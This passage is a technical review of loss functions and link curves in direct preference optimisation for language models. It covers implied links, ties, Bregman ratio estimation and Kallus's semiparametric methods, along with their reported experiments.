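Chawla and colleagues also analysed human answers to the car dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment. Their mixture attributed 59% of comparisons to a ranking favouring the protection of children and pregnant women, 26% to one favouring the protection of doctors and executives, and 15% to a third ranking. This suggests that a single score fits poorly, but the team had no independent check on the rankings. The percentages are shares of comparisons, so they don't show whether different people disagree or the same people change their minds.

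Human votes on chatbot responses are much sparser. *OSCAR* (2026) uses 1,689 votes from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, covering 80 prompts and six models. Six models give 15 pairs per prompt, or 1,200 in total, so each pair of responses has an average of 1.4 votes, while the triangle test needs about 1,340. Combining the prompts raises the average to 113 votes for each pair of models, but it also mixes prompts where the gaps between models differ. Like votes pooled from careful and careless raters, the combined votes could fail the test even if the link were correct for every prompt.

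Testing for differences between annotators requires a record of who gave each label and enough labels from each person to fit a separate steepness to their choices.

None of these studies compares logistic, probit and free curves on human votes between chatbot responses, so there is very little direct evidence about how well the logistic curve fits the human data used for DPO.

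## Changing the link or learning it from data

An engineer who doubts the logistic link can choose a different link in advance or estimate one from the preference data. Changing the loss may not change the link, because two losses that look different can imply the same one.

### The link implied by a loss

Suppose a share η of raters prefer y₁ to y₂, and training applies a loss φ to the margin m of each label. The average loss on the pair is

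ηφ(m) + (1 − η)φ(−m).

At the minimum its slope is zero, so

ηφ′(m) = (1 − η)φ′(−m).

Solving for η gives the vote share that goes with each margin. This is the implied link:

η = φ′(−m) / [φ′(m) + φ′(−m)].

DPO's loss, log(1 + e^−m), has slope −σ(−m), so the formula gives σ(m)/[σ(−m) + σ(m)], which is σ(m). The exponential loss, e^−m, gives e^m/(e^−m + e^m), which is σ(2m), a logistic curve twice as steep. Therefore, if the policy can fit every pair, training with the exponential loss at some β has the same optimum as DPO at twice that β. For the squared loss, (m − 1)², the condition reduces to m = 2η − 1, so the link is a straight line.

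| Loss | Formula | Implied vote share at margin m | Margin at a 75% share | Margin at a 99% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^−m) | σ(m) | 1.10 | 4.60 |
| Exponential | e^−m | σ(2m) | 0.55 | 2.30 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^m)² | σ(m) | 1.10 | 4.60 |
| Squared | (m − 1)² | (1 + m)/2 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | None | 1 | 1 |
| Probit | −log Φ(m), with Φ the normal curve | Φ(m) | 0.67 | 2.33 |

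Tang and colleagues list the first five of these losses, which all come from classification theory. (IPO uses the squared loss with a target of ½ instead of 1, which halves its margins.) The hinge loss has no link, because its best margin is 1 for any majority, whether 51% or 99%. The margin therefore reflects which response most people prefer, but not how large the majority is.

The Savage loss has exactly the same link as DPO but weights the pairs differently. As the margin falls from 0 to −5, DPO's weight on the label rises towards 1, while the Savage loss's weight drops from 0.25 to 0.01. It therefore almost ignores labels that strongly contradict the policy, which helps if those labels are mistakes. (Tang and colleagues list it among convex losses, but it isn't convex at negative margins.)

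Two losses with the same link recover the same rewards if the link is correct, but they distort the rewards differently if it is wrong. For example, if raters follow a probit model, the true rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and all three pairs are compared equally often, the gap between the top two rewards should be 2 times the gap between the bottom two. DPO gives a ratio of 2.30 and the exponential loss gives 2.26, so switching from DPO to the exponential loss barely reduces the error.

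Tang and colleagues also derive a rule for comparing β across losses. Near the reference policy, every smooth loss behaves like the squared loss with β multiplied by |φ″(0)/φ′(0)|. Differentiating the implied link shows that this factor is twice the link's slope at zero. The factor is 1 for the squared loss and ½ for the logistic loss, so DPO needs about twice the β to stay as close to the reference as the squared loss does.

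Their experiments suggest that β matters more than the shape of the loss. They trained models on human-labelled summaries with each of these losses except the probit, and with a truncated version of the squared loss, then used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to judge the results. Every loss reached a similar best quality at a similar KL divergence, but the two squared losses peaked at a β of about 1 and most of the others at about 10. Since the losses tested include one with a logistic link, one with a linear link and one with no link, this is indirect evidence that the link has little effect on the best win rate on this task. It doesn't show that any of the losses recovered the right rewards.

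### Ratio estimation

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* proposes a whole family of losses that keep the logistic link. Its approach, *Bregman preference optimisation* (BPO), treats training as the estimation of a ratio. The target is the probability of the opposite label divided by the probability of the observed one, (1 − η)/η, and the policy's estimate of it is R = e^−m. A *Bregman divergence*, the gap between a convex function h and its tangent line, measures the error. The target ratio is unknown, but the researchers prove that the following loss has the same minimum and needs only the labels:

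φ(m) = R h′(R) − h(R) − h′(1/R).

We can apply the rule for implied links to this formula. Its slope is

φ′(m) = −[R² h″(R) + h″(1/R)/R].

Replacing m with −m turns R into 1/R and gives φ′(−m) = φ′(m)/R. The minimum condition then becomes η/(1 − η) = 1/R = e^m, so the margin equals the log-odds for every choice of h, including the one that gives DPO.

The choice of h affects the weights. With h(R) = (R − 1)², the weight on an observed label rises from 4 at a margin of 0 to 109 at a margin of 4, whereas DPO's weight falls towards zero as the margin grows. If the labels on a pair are split, the pushes in the two directions still balance at the correct margin. If all the labels agree, this version pushes harder the further the policy has moved, which worsens DPO's problem with deterministic preferences.

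The researchers prefer a version that blends two choices of h and rescales the gradient. They report that it raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct to a length-adjusted win rate of 55.9% on AlpacaEval 2. In dialogue experiments with Pythia 2.8B, members of the family also improved on DPO's win rate and the variety of its responses. The ideal policy is the same as DPO's, so these gains can't come from a better account of how raters choose. The researchers attribute the potential benefit to limited model capacity and imperfect optimisation, which keep real training from reaching that ideal.

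### A fixed probit link

The most obvious alternative link is the probit. Using it in DPO takes one change to the code, from −log σ(m) to −log Φ(m). With enough votes, this removes the distortions caused by raters who follow a probit model.

If the raters are logistic, the probit link creates the opposite distortions. Take rewards of 0, 1 and 3 for A, B and C again. The probit link converts the raters' vote shares to margins of 0.62 for B over A, 1.18 for C over B and 1.67 for C over A. The largest margin is less than the sum of the other two. If the data contain only two of the three pairs, the inferred gap between C and B ranges from 1.7 to 2.4 times the gap between B and A, depending on which pair is missing.

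A probit loss is also more sensitive to mistakes, because its weight on a label has no upper limit. An engineer therefore needs some evidence for the normal curve's thin tails before adopting this loss, and the tests in the previous section rarely provide any.

### Ties

Some raters can't choose between two responses, and the Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for such ties. Developers usually discard these pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the Llama 3 team, who dropped pairs of similar responses, and the Qwen2 team, who kept only the best and worst of several samples. The paper adapts older statistical models to build two versions of DPO that use ties.

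Rao and Kupper's 1967 model assumes that a judge can't perceive small differences. If the perceived difference is below a threshold α, the judge declares a tie. The probability that the first response wins is σ(m − α), the probability that it loses is σ(−m − α), and the remaining probability is that of a tie.

Davidson's model of 1970 starts from Luce's choice axiom. It makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, so that

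P(first response wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−m + 2νe^(−m/2)),

where ν controls how common ties are. Chen, Yang and colleagues assume that equally good responses tie half the time, which requires α = log 3 in the first model and ν = 1 in the second. With ν = 1, Davidson's formula simplifies to σ(m/2)². This is the same as asking two independent raters, each of whom sees half the reward difference, and declaring a tie if they disagree.

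| Margin | Rao-Kupper: win, tie, lose | Davidson: win, tie, lose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 2 | 71%, 25%, 4% | 53%, 39%, 7% |
| 4 | 95%, 5%, 0.6% | 78%, 21%, 1.4% |

Discarding ties can make DPO's logistic link wrong, depending on which model describes the ties. Under Davidson's model, the odds of winning rather than losing are e^m for a reward gap of m, so the remaining votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and ordinary DPO is correct. Under Rao and Kupper's model, the remaining votes don't follow Bradley-Terry because their log-odds aren't additive. For rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the log-odds are 1.47 for each one-point gap and 2.80 for the two-point gap, which is 0.14 less than the sum for the two one-point gaps.

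In both new losses, DPO-RK and DPO-D, a clear preference pushes the margin up and a tie pulls it towards zero. The pull is stronger in DPO-RK, where its weight at a margin of 2 is 0.67, compared with 0.23 in DPO-D.

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model to translate Chinese and French into English, and Pythia 2.8B to summarise Reddit posts. For each sentence, the team sampled 32 translations and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For each Reddit post, the tied pair was the pair of summaries with the smallest margin under an earlier DPO model.

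Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response marked as the winner, lowered performance at nearly every level of KL divergence and kept the policy closer to the reference. If votes on a pair split evenly, the best margin is zero, so the policy should keep the reference policy's odds. DPO-RK and DPO-D, trained on the same pairs labelled as ties, also stayed closer to the reference but did not lose performance.

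This is a reason to record ties instead of forcing raters to choose. It doesn't show which model describes people better, because no person declared any of these ties.

### Recovering a policy without knowing the link

A tie model or a probit curve can be just as wrong as the logistic one. Kallus instead estimates the curve from data. His *semiparametric preference optimisation* (SPO) is semiparametric because it combines a structured part, the rewards implied by a policy, with a curve that can have any increasing shape.

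Votes on only three responses can't determine both the rewards and the link curve. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and raters follow a probit model. They choose B over A 84.1% of the time, C over B 97.7% of the time and C over A 99.9% of the time. Reward gaps of 1, 2 and 3 fit these shares with the normal curve, but gaps of 1, 1.5 and 2.5 fit them equally well with another increasing curve.

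Adding a fourth response, D, can show the relative sizes of the reward gaps. Suppose D has a reward of 2, and raters choose D over B 84.1% of the time and C over D 84.1% of the time, the same share that choose B over A. Under any strictly increasing link, equal shares mean equal reward gaps. The gap between C and B consists of two such gaps, so it must be exactly twice the gap between B and A. This result requires only that the link is strictly increasing and applies to every pair.

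Kallus's proof generalises this argument. Suppose a policy's log-ratio gaps explain the votes through some increasing curve. Each true gap is then g(t), where t is the policy's gap and g is an increasing function. The gaps among any three responses add up under both the policy and the truth, so

g(u + v) = g(u) + g(v).

This is Cauchy's functional equation. If it holds for enough values of u and v, then g(1) is ten times g(0.1), a hundred times g(0.01) and so on. An increasing function with this property must be a straight line through the origin. The policy's gaps are therefore the true gaps multiplied by a constant.

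If each prompt has only two possible responses, there are no gaps to add, and the argument shows only that g(−u) = −g(u). A dataset with one pair per prompt never contains a complete triangle, meaning all three comparisons among three responses to the same prompt, so in practice the method relies on the network generalising across prompts.

### Fixing the scale with a KL budget

The unknown constant doesn't matter because Kallus sets a limit on the average KL divergence and chooses β to meet it.

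In the running example, the best policy at β = 1 has probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 and a divergence of 0.32. If a method returns rewards of 0, 3 and 6 instead of 0, 1 and 2, β has to be 3 to meet a budget of 0.32, which gives the same three probabilities. The budget has to be below 1.61, the divergence of always answering C, because any budget above that would leave β undetermined.

Finding β is a search over a single number, and it needs prompts but no labels. Kallus shows that with m prompts, the resulting error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m. For a trained policy π_θ, the rescaled policy is proportional to

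π_ref(y|x)^(1−1/β) × π_θ(y|x)^(1/β).

Sampling exactly from the combined policy would require summing over every possible continuation of the response. Kallus's practical version instead mixes the two models' scores for each next token in the same proportions, which is a good approximation while the policies stay close to each other.

### Fitting the curve for each policy

*Profiled SPO* (PSPO) is the most direct way to learn the curve. For a candidate policy, it calculates the log-ratio gap of every pair, then uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm described earlier to fit the increasing curve that makes the labels most probable. It records the resulting likelihood and searches for the policy with the highest one.

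Suppose three kinds of pair have vote shares of 60%, 75% and 90%. A policy with gaps of 1, 2 and 3 and a policy with gaps of 1, 2 and 10 both allow a perfect fit. A policy with gaps of 2, 1 and 3 has the first two in the wrong order, so the algorithm merges their shares into 67.5% and the average loss rises by 0.009. The likelihood therefore depends only on the order of the gaps. Their sizes come from the requirement that gaps between the same responses add up.

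Kallus proves that PSPO approaches the best policy as the data grow, but does not establish how quickly. PSPO is also awkward to train because the fitted curve is a series of flat steps. On a flat step, a small change to the policy leaves the curve's value unchanged, so gradients carry little information. His implementation alternates between updating the policy and refitting the curve. For the language model, it also smooths the steps and mixes in 5% of the logistic curve.

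### Smoothing the votes instead

*Orthogonalised SPO* (OSPO) replaces the steps with a smooth estimate. For each candidate policy, it estimates the vote share at a given gap by averaging the labels of pairs with similar gaps, giving more weight to the closest ones. It then adjusts the policy to make the labels more probable under this estimate. Kallus recommends leaving each label out of its own average so that it doesn't help to predict itself.

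Mistakes in the estimated curve do little harm. Near the right policy, their contribution to the policy's error is roughly proportional to their square, so halving them cuts the contribution to a quarter. Kallus calls this *orthogonality*. If the true curve is smooth enough, a suitable estimator makes the contribution negligible compared with ordinary sampling error.

OSPO doesn't require the estimated curve to increase, so a policy that reverses every preference fits the votes just as well through a decreasing curve. That policy would favour the worst responses. After training, Kallus checks whether larger gaps go with more votes for the first response, and reverses the sign if they don't.

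### Comparing pairs with pairs

*Ranking SPO* (RSPO) needs no link function. It takes two labelled pairs at a time, adds their margins, each measured as winner minus loser, and aims to make the sum positive as often as possible.

Suppose the labels agree with the policy on one pair and contradict it on another. If the margins are 3 and −1, the sum is 2, which counts as a success. If they are 1 and −3, the sum is −2. The policy therefore does best if it gives large margins to pairs on which raters are consistent and small margins to pairs on which they often disagree. Checking one pair at a time would show only whether each winner ranks above its loser.

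RSPO's guarantee is weaker than OSPO's for complex policy classes. In one of Kallus's examples, OSPO's error shrinks like n^(−1/4) with n labelled pairs, while RSPO's shrinks like n^(−1/12), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data with OSPO and about 4,000 times as much with RSPO. These are upper bounds under particular assumptions, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

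Counting positive sums also gives no usable gradient, so Kallus replaces the count with a logistic loss:

L = Σ log(1 + e^−(m_i + m_j)), summed over pairs i and j.

He calls this *pairs-of-pairs DPO*. It takes little more compute than DPO, because all B² terms for a batch of B pairs are computed from the same B margins, but his theorem for RSPO doesn't cover it.

The logistic loss reintroduces the logistic link. Let L_i and L_j be the log-odds of the votes on two pairs. When the two labels agree, the log-odds that both favour the first response are L_i + L_j, and the loss is lowest when m_i + m_j equals that sum. When the labels disagree, the same reasoning gives m_i − m_j = L_i − L_j. Both conditions hold if every margin equals the log-odds of its own pair, which is also DPO's solution. Pairs-of-pairs DPO therefore has the same target as DPO if the policy can fit every pair. Any robustness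 to a wrong link has to come from how the loss balances errors across pairs when the policy can't fit them all.

### What the guarantees assume

All three methods still assume one reward per response and one shared curve, so the limits described earlier for a learned link apply to them.

Votes reveal much less about rewards without a shared curve. Kallus considers a model in which each pair can have its own curve, provided that equally good responses split the vote evenly. Equal vote shares then don't imply equal gaps in reward, and the votes show only which response in a pair is better. That is enough to find the relative sizes of these gaps for very simple rewards, such as weighted sums of a few features, but generally not for a flexible policy.

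The theorems also assume that the policy class contains the best policy. If it doesn't, each of the three methods approaches its own closest approximation, and these can differ. A good fit to the votes no longer guarantees a good policy, so SPO doesn't solve the problem that AuxDPO addresses.

### Simulated choices with a varied link

Kallus tested the methods in two experiments, both with simulated raters, so that he could change the link while keeping the rewards the same. In the first, each prompt was a list of 20 random numbers and the policy chose among 10 actions. A small random network defined the rewards, and the policies had the same architecture, so they could represent the best policy. The raters followed the link

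½σ(4(u − s)) + ½σ(4(u + s)),

where u is the reward difference and s ranges from 0 to 1.5. At s = 0, the link is logistic.

| Reward difference | Vote share, s = 0 | Vote share, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 50.9% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 56.0% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 94.0% |
| 3 | More than 99.99% | 99.9% |

The wine taster who favours the first glass would produce a curve of this shape if someone randomised the order, where s is the value of coming first. For s to be 1.5, the bias would have to be so large that the taster chose the first of two equal wines 99.8% of the time.

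Each run used 1,000 preference pairs, and Kallus repeated every setting 1,000 times. He compared the policies' average reward at a KL divergence of 0.2, so getting the overall scale wrong did not put DPO at a disadvantage.

With the logistic link, all the methods did well. As s grew, DPO's reward fell. Pairs-of-pairs DPO changed little under small departures from the logistic link but declined under larger ones, which Kallus attributes to its logistic loss. PSPO's reward was lower than the others' at first but hardly changed as s increased. OSPO did best at every setting.

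The results support the theory, but the link in the experiment departed from the logistic far more than a probit link does. At s = 1.5, doubling the reward difference from 1 to 2 multiplies the log-odds by 11.5, compared with 2.25 for probit raters. The experiment shows that a badly wrong link can harm DPO and that learning the curve can prevent that harm, but it doesn't show how much a team would gain with ordinary raters.

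### The Qwen3 experiment

The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model lightly fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. The model wrote two responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and a separate reward model scored them. Kallus treated these scores as the true rewards, rescaled their differences to a standard deviation of 1 and drew labels from the same family of links without the factor of 4. He then trained a small set of added weights with each method and compared rewards at a KL divergence of 0.5.

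The results were again similar across methods when the link was logistic, and DPO fell behind as the link moved further from logistic. PSPO and OSPO were noisier than in the first experiment, which is consistent with their more complicated training. Pairs-of-pairs DPO was the most stable of the new methods, which makes it the easiest to try, but it has the weakest theoretical support for working under any link.

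Kallus ran only four repetitions and cautions that the results "should be read qualitatively". Each training run was also very short, by default 100 steps with four pairs per step, so its policy updates used about 400 of the 5,000 pairs. He tested the policies on 64 of the same prompts. The policies probably stopped well before minimising their losses, so the differences may partly reflect how each method begins to learn. Because a formula produced every label, the experiment can't show whether people's choices depart from the logistic curve enough to justify the extra work.
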